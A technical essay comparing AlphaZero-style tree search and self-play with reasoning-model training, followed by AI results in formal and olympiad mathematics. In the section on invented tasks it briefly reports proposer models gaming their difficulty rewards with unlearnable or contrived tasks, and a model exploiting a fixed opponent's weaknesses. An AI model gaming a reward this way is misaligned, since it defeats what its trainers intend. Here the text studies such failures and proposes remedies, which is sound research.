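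Yet the imitation policy, with its more varied choices, guided the search better. The stronger policy was better only for training the value network. A policy that wins more often by itself is therefore not always the best one to guide a search. Anyone who builds a tree search around a reasoning model has to consider this too, because reinforcement learning may have narrowed the range of steps the model proposes.

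### Learning from a stronger version of oneself

AlphaZero's training is a case of a more general method called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method at about the time DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero. In expert iteration, the network is the apprentice and the tree search is the expert. The apprentice plays games, the expert recommends moves for positions from those games, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the recommendations. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger too.

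In tests on a 9-by-9 Hex board, a network trained to imitate plain tree search played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games. Search guided by the network beat plain search 97% of the time, whereas doubling the number of simulations in plain search raised its win rate to only 56%. Later in training, networks playing without any search comfortably beat the search-based experts from earlier rounds, so the networks had learned what the search found.

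Anthony and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of the two learning signals. They gave expert iteration and REINFORCE the same starting network and measured progress against the number of times each method ran a network. Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily in all five runs. The evidence comes from one small game, but it supports Jang's argument that a network learns more from a target for every move than from a result for the whole game.

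Part of the benefit comes from training the network to imitate all the search's probabilities instead of only its chosen move. A network trained this way predicted the search's choice about as well as one trained only on the chosen moves, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger. When the search rates two moves nearly equal, the network can learn from the full probabilities that confusing them matters little, so training can focus on positions where a mistake would do more harm.

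STaR, the method from 2022 that trains a model on its own successful solutions, keeps this loop but replaces the tree search with sampling:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set.
2. The program keeps the solutions whose answers are correct. Where the model failed, it gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
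3. The program trains the original model on the solutions it kept, and the improved model starts the next round.

Without the hints, the update is a simple policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No average is subtracted from the reward, so wrong solutions have no effect. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the group average, which makes wrong solutions less probable, and it updates the model after each batch instead of after a whole round. Current training is therefore very close to expert iteration in small steps, if a sampler with a verifier counts as an expert.

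There is a good case for calling it expert iteration when a language model trains on its own verified answers. The expert doesn't have to be a tree search, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) presents a form of expert iteration without one. According to Anthony and colleagues, progress depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the apprentice can match it. A model that answers a question correctly 25% of the time has a 90% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts. A verifier can pick out the correct answer, so the model and verifier together solve problems much better than the model alone. When the model learns from the selected answers, its performance moves towards that of the combined system, just as AlphaZero's network moves towards its search.

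But much of this expert's strength comes from the verifier, which in mathematics usually has the correct answer that the model lacks. AlphaZero's search finds better moves using only the rules and its own estimates, even in a position where nobody knows who should win. A sampler with a verifier can provide training examples only for problems whose answers can be checked, and only when at least one attempt succeeds. Anthony and colleagues also expect an expert to explore and to find strong sequences of moves far from what the apprentice would play, but sampling is limited by the model's own probabilities. If a model has a 0.01% chance per attempt of writing the necessary idea, eight attempts will include it for about one such question in 1,250.

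GRPO also makes only one comparison, among complete answers that all start from the question. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes an older method that compared actions at every position. The program ran many rollouts after each possible action, then trained the policy to prefer the action with the best average result and reject the others. Doing this at every step of a chain of thought would require sampling many continuations from each step, which usually takes too much compute.

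Sampling answers and checking them with a verifier therefore provides the kind of training signal that search does, but only for whole answers, not for the steps inside them. This signal is more dependable than the one from tree search. A search with a poor value network can teach moves that are worse than the ones the network already preferred, and DeepSeek had trouble training a value model good enough to avoid this. A verifier that compares an answer with the known one makes few such mistakes, although it can still reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

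## Self-play with and without an opponent

A model that learns from its own attempts needs a supply of problems. AlphaZero never ran out of them, because every game produced new positions and its opponent improved as fast as it did. In basic RLVR, people provide the problems, which don't get harder as the model improves. Several groups have tried to remove this limit and call their methods self-play, though only some involve an opponent.

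### What an equal opponent provides

In self-play, a system trains against itself or an earlier version of itself, or on tasks that either one sets. The older sense of the term covers only play against an opponent. That kind of self-play suits two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and researchers were using it for checkers by 1959.

When a program plays against a copy of itself, its opponent is always about equally strong, so it wins about half its games and the results stay informative. The games also become harder without anyone planning it. When the program discovers a trick, its copy has the trick too, so the program must then learn to counter it.

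The rules also determine who won. Human Go players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, which takes judgement. Jang explained to Dwarkesh that Go programs instead use the Tromp–Taylor rules, under which a game ends when both players pass in succession and a simple count gives the score.

Ordinary RLVR has an equivalent of only the last property, its verifier, and its fixed set of problems becomes less useful for training as the model improves. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt receives the same verdict. With eight attempts per problem, this happens with fewer than 1% of problems if the model succeeds half the time, 43% if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 92% if it succeeds 99% of the time.

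### Copies that play each other

The closest equivalent to AlphaZero's self-play is a language model playing games against itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, with instructions that tell it which player it is. It reasons in text before each move, and a program applies the rules. The training update then favours the winner's text over the loser's.

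Moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so the program keeps a separate average result for each side and rewards a player only for beating its side's average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote little more than its move.

After 400 training steps on games alone, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%. Practising only poker raised the average to 43.4%.

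It is surprising that playing poker helps with mathematics. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for habits common to both, and found that late in training the model worked case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. This doesn't show that the games taught it the habit. Models with more previous training also gained much less. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose only from 60.4% to 61.8%. Part of the base model's large gain may therefore come from practising reasoning before it answers, whatever the task.

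In a separate run of the experiment, the model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rather than an equal one.

| Training step | Self-play: wins against itself 16 steps earlier | Fixed opponent: wins against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the second model learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses. Its rising win rate could also mean that it was playing better, but it gained less on the reasoning tests, which supports their reading. The steady figures in the middle column don't show progress by themselves, since two copies that learned nothing would also split their games. Self-play also soon stops helping in games this small, because two copies that play noughts and crosses perfectly will always draw and can't improve further by playing each other.

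### A model that sets its own problems

A mathematics problem has no opposing player, so researchers have given the opponent's role to a proposer, which invents tasks for a solver. The proposer and solver usually start as the same model.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used tasks about short Python programs. A program might double a number and add one, so that the input 3 gives the output 7. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 7, or write the program after seeing several pairs of inputs and outputs. The proposer writes programs and inputs but needn't supply the answers, because Python computes them. A filter rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice.

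With this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average over coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though the training included no mathematics problems. The best earlier model of its size in the comparison, trained on 57,000 problems people had collected, averaged 48.6 overall.

The "zero" in the name refers to tasks, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The gain depended on the model. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used problems supplied by people.

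*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does without Python as well. It trains two copies of a model in turn: a proposer that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of its ten answers matched that one. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6 to 49.1.

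*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero ungrounded and Absolute Zero grounded. In Absolute Zero, something outside the model can show that its answer is wrong, whereas R-Zero treats a wrong answer as correct if the solver gives it often enough.

### Bugs made to order

Software offers a richer supply of tasks, because tests can show whether a repair works. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model to break programs and to mend them:

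1. The model explores a real software project, works out how to run its tests and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
2. A series of automatic checks confirms that the bug is real. Tests that used to pass must now fail, and every altered file must contribute to the failure.
3. The same model, in its other role, receives the damaged project and the missing tests, and typically makes eight attempts at a repair. An attempt succeeds only if all the tests pass.
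4. Some failed repairs become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make by accident.

The model was a 32-billion-weight version of Meta's Code World Model, trained for 150 steps on 512 H100 processors. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, both collections of real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests for the same projects.

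In another run, the model only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play, and it did worse. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of new bugs. But that model also had no practice at making bugs, which requires understanding a project, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The method also relied on human work, since people had written all the projects and their knowledge was in the code.

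### How hard a task should be

A proposer needs a reward, and the solver's success rate is the obvious thing to base it on. R-Zero's formula is

reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The program then subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Absolute Zero pays 1 minus the success rate, but nothing if all attempts succeed or all fail. The table applies both formulas to eight attempts and treats a match with the most common answer as a success.

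| Successes out of eight | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward | p · (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the variance of a verdict of 1 or 0, which measures how much the verdicts differ from one attempt to the next. It is greatest when the success rate p is one half. The solver learns by comparing successes with failures, so it can learn most from a task that gives plenty of both. Huang and colleagues also show theoretically that the solver's distance from the best possible solver is at least an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This supports aiming for one half but doesn't prove that learning is fastest there, because the true distance may be well above the minimum.

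R-Zero's reward thus tries to produce the condition that an equal opponent creates automatically, in which the learner succeeds about half the time.

Absolute Zero gives the proposer the highest reward when exactly one of eight attempts at a task succeeds. Aiming for a true success rate of one in eight is risky, though, because all eight attempts at such a task fail 34% of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward. Wei and colleagues use a similar reward and calculate that, with eight attempts, the best target is a true success rate of around one in five.

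Rewarding the proposer for making bugs of the right difficulty may not matter much. When Wei and colleagues rewarded it only for producing valid bugs and ignored how often the solver repaired them, the final model was almost as good. They suspect that the proposer learns little from a single noisy reward value about what makes a bug hard.

### Starting from random weights

All these models had learned from human text before self-play began. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with random weights, as AlphaZero did. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language. A second network, the learner, trains to predict the bytes those programs output.

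They first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. That would fail because random bytes are maximally hard to predict but contain nothing to learn. Their final reward compares the direction in which training has recently moved the learner's weights with the direction in which a new program's output would push them. The reward is highest when the push is strong and closely matches the recent direction. Output that the learner has mastered hardly pushes the weights, while noise should push them in unrelated directions.

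The generator found programs that print recognisable sequences, including one for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Cowsik and colleagues found no Fibonacci program among 164 million drawn at random. The learner's predictions improved steadily with more computation on text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. They improved much more slowly when it trained on randomly drawn programs. Given enough examples in its input, the learner could reverse a string of characters almost perfectly.

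This is good evidence that self-play can teach general patterns such as copying and repetition. It can't teach facts about the world, such as the name of a capital city, because no program the generator produces depends on them. Practice on human-designed artificial grammars worked better for text and computer code. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, over a thousand times fewer than the model that trained on bugs. Cowsik and colleagues also used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the weights.

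### One model exploring alone

Microsoft's "Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play", or RLSP, uses the term "self-play" in a broad sense. Ye, Pham and colleagues describe the method's three parts in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*. The model first imitates demonstrations of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it then receives one reward for exploring and another from a verifier for a correct answer. In the simplest version, the exploration reward encourages the model to take more intermediate steps.

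RLSP improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 23% on the MATH-500 test and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 10% on the 2024 AIME. The models also began to backtrack and check their work. But the model has no opponent and doesn't set its own tasks, so by the definition above RLSP is ordinary RLVR with a bonus for exploring. Ye and colleagues present reasoning as a guided search, so the resemblance to AlphaZero that interests them is the search rather than the opponent.

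The table compares the systems by the three things that self-play provides in Go.

| System | Equal opponent | Tasks that adapt to the model | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Rules of the game |
| SPIRAL | Yes | Yes, until it masters the game | Rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | No, a proposer | Yes | Python |
| R-Zero | No, a proposer | Yes | A vote among the solver's answers |
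| Self-play SWE-RL | No, a proposer | Yes | Tests that the proposer selected |
| Zero-data pretraining | No, a proposer | Yes | The program's actual output |
| RLSP | No | No | A verifier |

### How invented tasks go wrong

A proposer differs from an opponent because it can make tasks difficult in ways that teach nothing. In Go, a player makes the game difficult for the other player by playing well, and defending against good play is what the other player needs to learn.

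Wei and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a bug-maker could insert code that fails at random with whatever probability earns the highest reward, then scramble the whole project so that the solver can't find it. The solver could do nothing to improve its chances. A less drastic strategy is to stick to one narrow type of task, such as multiplication, and use longer numbers whenever the solver improves. The success rate would stay ideal, but the solver would learn nothing beyond that type of task.

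These strategies are theoretical. In their experiment, the problem was that the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, when its instructions simply asked for bugs. Instructions to delete large pieces of code, or to undo past improvements from the project's history, gave the solver more to learn from.

R-Zero had a problem with wrong answers because it treated the solver's most common answer as the official one. If five of the solver's ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 20, the proposer earns the full reward and 12 becomes the official answer, even if the right one is 15. GPT-4o judged 79% of the official answers correct in the first round and 63% in the third. The solver's average score peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 46.5 after the fourth.

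Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline. The model with 4 billion weights kept improving until only 49% of its official answers were right by a stricter count, with Gemini as the judge. A model with 0.6 billion weights got worse after the first round, when 71% were still right. Huang and colleagues suspect that models that train only on their own output also lose variety or amplify their biases. Variety mattered, because removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the larger model's score from 49.1 to 45.8.

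A reliable verifier doesn't prevent such failures. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied proposers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The solver had to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible, and the proposer invented easier problems related to the unsolved ones. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it increasingly produced long, contrived statements that joined many alternatives with "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the fixed problems. The solver could prove many of them but gained little from doing so.

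Keeping the proposer fixed avoided this drift, and AlphaProof also generates its practice variants with a fixed model. But the solver soon learned to solve the problems a fixed proposer could generate. Training could also stall when the solver's attempts became nearly identical, as happened under a method similar to GRPO. The solver then solved each problem either every time or never, so the proposer received no reward to learn from.

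Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide, which is another copy of the model. It scores each invented problem for its relevance to the unsolved one and for how clearly it is stated. With the guide, the proposer kept writing normal-looking problems. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the shape of the learning curves that the full method would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, about 7 points more than reinforcement learning without a proposer. Without the guide, they estimate 65.5%. This 1.6-point difference is small, since the estimates can vary by about 1.1 points.

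After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the problems than a related 671-billion-weight model solved with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller model because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. Still, it was making progress on problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

Other remedies bring back some human material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* gives the proposer a few human examples and selects tasks of medium difficulty. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large collections of real code or documents and keeping the proposer close to its instructions. They want to limit how far self-play runs, whereas in Go it works to let it run as far as it can. Work on self-play continues, and *LongZero* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long texts, traces the idea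 back to AlphaGo Zero.

### What self-play missed in Go

Even in Go self-play leaves gaps. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained programs, called adversaries, whose only purpose was to beat the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for their research, shows how the first one won:

1. The adversary secures a small corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo.
2. It scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, and correctly judges that it is far ahead.
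3. KataGo passes before it has captured them. The adversary passes too, and the game is over.
4. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. KataGo gets no points for its unsecured area, and the adversary wins with its corner.

KataGo's network without search plays about as well as a top-100 European professional, yet the adversary beat it in 99% of games. When KataGo ran eight simulations per move, the adversary still won 87.8% of games, using an exact model of how KataGo would respond. The attack stopped working when KataGo searched more than that.

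Passing too early is a real mistake under these rules, which Go programs also train under, even though human players would have declared the weak stones dead and given KataGo the game. The researchers then changed KataGo so that this trick no longer worked and trained new adversaries against it. The new adversaries found a different strategy, which works even when KataGo searches a great deal.

A program that plays only itself trains on the positions that it and its copies tend to reach. Those positions would rarely include ones where an opponent has deliberately given up most of the board, so the program gets little practice at punishing that strategy, and a 50% win rate against its own copies can't reveal the weakness. The adversaries found the weakness because they trained against a fixed opponent. Training this way was a drawback in SPIRAL because it encouraged the model to exploit one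 player's habits, but it is a good way to discover those habits.

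## Mathematical proof, where both approaches have been tried

AlphaGo and reasoning models mostly work on different tasks, which makes their methods hard to compare. Mathematical proof is the main exception. In 2024, DeepMind attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with a system modelled closely on AlphaZero. In 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI attempted that year's problems with language models that reasoned in ordinary language. The IMO is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students, who work on six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours.

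### How Lean makes proof resemble Go

In an ordinary written proof, readers have to judge for themselves whether each step follows. Lean, the proof-checking language from the self-play experiments of Bailey and colleagues, removes the need for this. It keeps a list of goals, each consisting of some assumptions and a statement to prove. The user enters a tactic, which is an instruction such as "split this into cases" or "apply this theorem". Lean either rejects the tactic or replaces the goal with whatever is left to prove, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. A proof that n² + n is always even might begin like this:

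```
Goal:     n is a whole number; show that n² + n is even
Tactic:   split into cases, n even and n odd
Goal 1:   n is even; show that n² + n is even
Goal 2:   n is odd; show that n² + n is even
```

The list of goals is an exact position, and Lean determines which tactics are legal. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that developers can therefore reward a search using a reliable verdict instead of a person's or a model's opinion. Lean also reduces a problem that tree search has with text, where the same idea can be worded in many ways. If two tactics leave exactly the same goals, a program can detect that they lead to the same position.

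Lean still differs from Go in two ways. A tactic can contain any formula or refer to any known theorem, so there is no complete list of legal moves. Also, every game of Go has a winner, but a failed proof attempt doesn't show that the statement is false. AlphaProof therefore couldn't start from random weights as AlphaZero did.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described its method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's network first trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, which taught it the basic syntax and structure of mathematics.

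Reinforcement learning then required far more Lean problems than people had written. According to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a translator based on Gemini turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslation can be useful for practice, because Lean can still check a proof of the resulting statement.

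AlphaProof's search closely follows AlphaZero's. Each node of the tree is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. The network proposes tactics and estimates the value of each state. After a search, the visit counts at the root give a better policy than the network's initial policy, as in Go.

The main change deals with tactics that leave several goals to prove, like the split into even and odd numbers above. Both cases must be proved, so the tree has an "AND node" at which every branch must succeed. This node plays a similar role to the opponent in Go, where a winning move has to work against every reply.

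Lean protects this training from the problem DeepSeek had with its own tree search, in which errors in the value model led to poor training data. If AlphaProof's value estimates are wrong, the search may waste time or miss a proof, but Lean will reject any false proof.

On especially hard problems, AlphaProof keeps training while it searches for a proof. According to Particle.news, it generates many variants of the problem, tries to prove them and learns from the results. AlphaGo's weights, by contrast, stayed fixed during a match.

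At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, 21 of them from AlphaProof, and finished one point short of a gold medal. But they didn't work under contest conditions. The problems first had to be translated into formal languages, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, and solving them took several days of computing, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

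### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six IMO problems, for 35 points. In Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain that Gemini worked directly from the official problems and wrote its proofs in natural language within the time limit (quoted in The American Bazaar). OpenAI's model also kept to the two sessions and had no internet access or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Neither model needed a translation into Lean, but people had to mark the proofs. The IMO's graders marked Google's, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

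Google and OpenAI have published much less about these methods than DeepMind has about AlphaProof. Both companies used general-purpose reasoning models, according to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). The Decoder reports that Deep Think also used reinforcement learning aimed at multi-step reasoning and proof, extra thinking time, and parallel lines of thought. Google also gave the competition version a selection of good solutions to past IMO problems and general advice on approaching them. These may not have been essential, since a DeepMind researcher later said that a version without them could reach the same score.

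Following several ideas at once resembles a search, which fits Hassabis's comparison with AlphaGo. But the public descriptions contain no reference to a search tree, visit counts or a value network. They fit AlphaGo's method no better than they fit a model that writes several long chains of thought and combines them.

### The 2026 olympiad

A year later, the Chinese social media company RedNote scored a perfect 42 points with its model dots-note-3.0, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

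The most detailed account of a method comes from Nvidia, whose system scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a search over whole proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool:

1. Three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model write 384 proofs of a problem. Eight different prompts steer them towards different approaches, such as proving smaller results first or looking for counterexamples.
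2. Two of the versions judge every proof, eight times each. The search accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements call it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the program takes up to 16 of the best and sends them back to the models with criticisms. The models write 192 revised proofs, which go through the same checks.
4. This continues for up to eight rounds. A larger panel of judgements then chooses which proof to submit.

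This process keeps alternatives open, evaluates them and chooses which to develop further. Unlike AlphaProof, it evaluates complete proofs instead of positions partway through one, and it can't be certain that a proof is correct. At the end of the contest, it estimated its total score at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave it. A separate group of models made the same mistake. The whole difference came from two problems where the models gave too much credit to proofs that earned only one point each. Running more checks doesn't help much when all the checkers miss the same errors.

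Other systems solved the same problems in Lean. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to prove all six for about $8 each, starting from Lean versions that the company Axiom had prepared. Their program has no search tree. The table shows how much the methods vary.

| Year | System | Language of the proofs | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | AlphaProof: tree search, plus training on variants | 28 points |
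| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary | Several lines of thought in parallel | 35 points |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary | General-purpose reasoning; few details published | 35 points |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | Ordinary | Rounds of writing, judging and revising whole proofs | 30 points |
| 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | Formal | One proof, repeatedly repaired with Lean's feedback | All six proved |

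By 2026 the strongest models needed little help from the programs that ran them. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models running in their own companies' coding agents with the same models running in another program, AutoFyn. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems in both. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its own company's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. But the weaker models never solved the third problem in 18 attempts across both kinds of program.

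### AlphaEvolve and searches that work like evolution

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's coding agent, searches for programs instead of proofs. A language model alters existing programs, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the better ones are more likely to be altered again. By late May 2025, mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched the best on 36.

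AlphaEvolve performs a search, since it keeps many candidate programs, scores them and chooses which to extend. AlphaGo searched to choose its next move, and it passed every result back along the path to improve its estimate of the move that began the path. AlphaEvolve has no such move to choose, because each candidate is a complete program with its own score, and a good descendant doesn't raise its parent's score. AlphaEvolve also doesn't need a value network to predict how an unfinished attempt will turn out, because it can test every candidate directly.

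DeepMind combined the two kinds of search in AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how the system evolves a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that may contain gaps. Language models alter the sketches using Lean's feedback and can call AlphaProof to fill a gap with its tree search. An unfinished proof has no objective score, so other models rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings and uses P-UCB, a relative of AlphaGo's PUCT rule, to choose which sketch to develop.

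The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 other open statements. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a system that includes AlphaGo-style tree search producing new mathematics.

### Does the tree still help?

Moalla and colleagues built h1 to test whether such elaborate systems are necessary. It gives a language model a Lean file to edit and tools to look up theorems and test parts of a proof. Lean reports errors and remaining goals after every edit. When the model submits a proof that fails the final check, it writes a summary of what it has proved and learned, then continues from the same file. In one successful attempt, the model wrote 1,123 of these summaries.

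The model decides when to drop an approach and what to try next. In effect, h1 extends a chain of thought over hours or days. This differs from AlphaGo's search, but it gives the model a reliable check at each edit, which an ordinary chain of thought lacks.

AlphaProof solved 50 of 100 formal versions of research conjectures whose solutions are known. h1, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 50 of the same 100 with a spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem, and 64 with a limit of $4.89. DeepSeek's model is much newer than AlphaProof, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

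Comparing h1 with AlphaProof Nexus is more informative, because both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results below cover five open Erdős problems.

| System | Attempts | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus, with evolution and AlphaProof | 1 | 76% | $317 |
| Its basic agent, a simple loop | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |

The average covers only five problems, the ones that all three systems solved at least once. It therefore leaves out a sixth, Erdős 125, on which the more elaborate search did best. The full AlphaProof Nexus solved it, while Lean ran out of time on all 16 of h1's attempts. Still, the general finding doesn't depend only on Meta's tests of its own program. DeepMind's researchers had already found that their basic agent could beat their full system at a lower cost if they ran it enough times.

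How the program presents Lean to the model also matters a great deal. With the same Gemini model and a $20 limit per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 university competition problems, while AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved 18. After each round of feedback, AxProverBase makes the model rewrite the whole proof, whereas h1 lets it make small changes. If researchers compare a tree search with a badly designed loop, they may credit the tree with gains that come from something else.

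Tree search may still be worthwhile for weaker models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 program-verification tasks with a plain loop, but that no weaker model came close to solving them all. It proposes tree search for models that get stuck on one approach. This agrees with AutoFyn's results, in which the surrounding program helped weaker models most.

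### How AI produced the theorems of 2026

The year's best-known results came mostly from general-purpose models, working alone or in teams. In May, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem "in one shot", as Quanta Magazine puts it. Of these results, this one comes closest to a long chain of thought used on its own.

In August, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Anthropic says Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude used 60 sub-agents and 31 million tokens over several days, according to 0dev's *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*, and the proof was later formalized in Lean.

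In September, OpenAI used a much larger team of agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Its internal model proved that they can. Moalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures of about 10,000 agents exchanging millions of messages over 88 hours.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November, working with Claude. In a note quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

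Mathematicians had long been able to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different number system, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Claude's decisive suggestion was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing construction from number theory. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November.

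Lean was essential for establishing that the proof is correct. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and a draft in ordinary language passed 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the proof and the statement it proves, after checks with several independent programs. The statement needs checking because Lean can't verify that a formula means what its author intended. When h1 worked through a collection of open conjectures, it "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem proved two decades earlier, because the Lean version lacked one of the conjecture's conditions.

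In December, DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some number systems, numbers can break down into primes in more than one way, and a structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The new theorem shows that, across one family of number systems, the class group has an average of exactly two elements for which five copies combine to give the identity. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for three copies in 1971.

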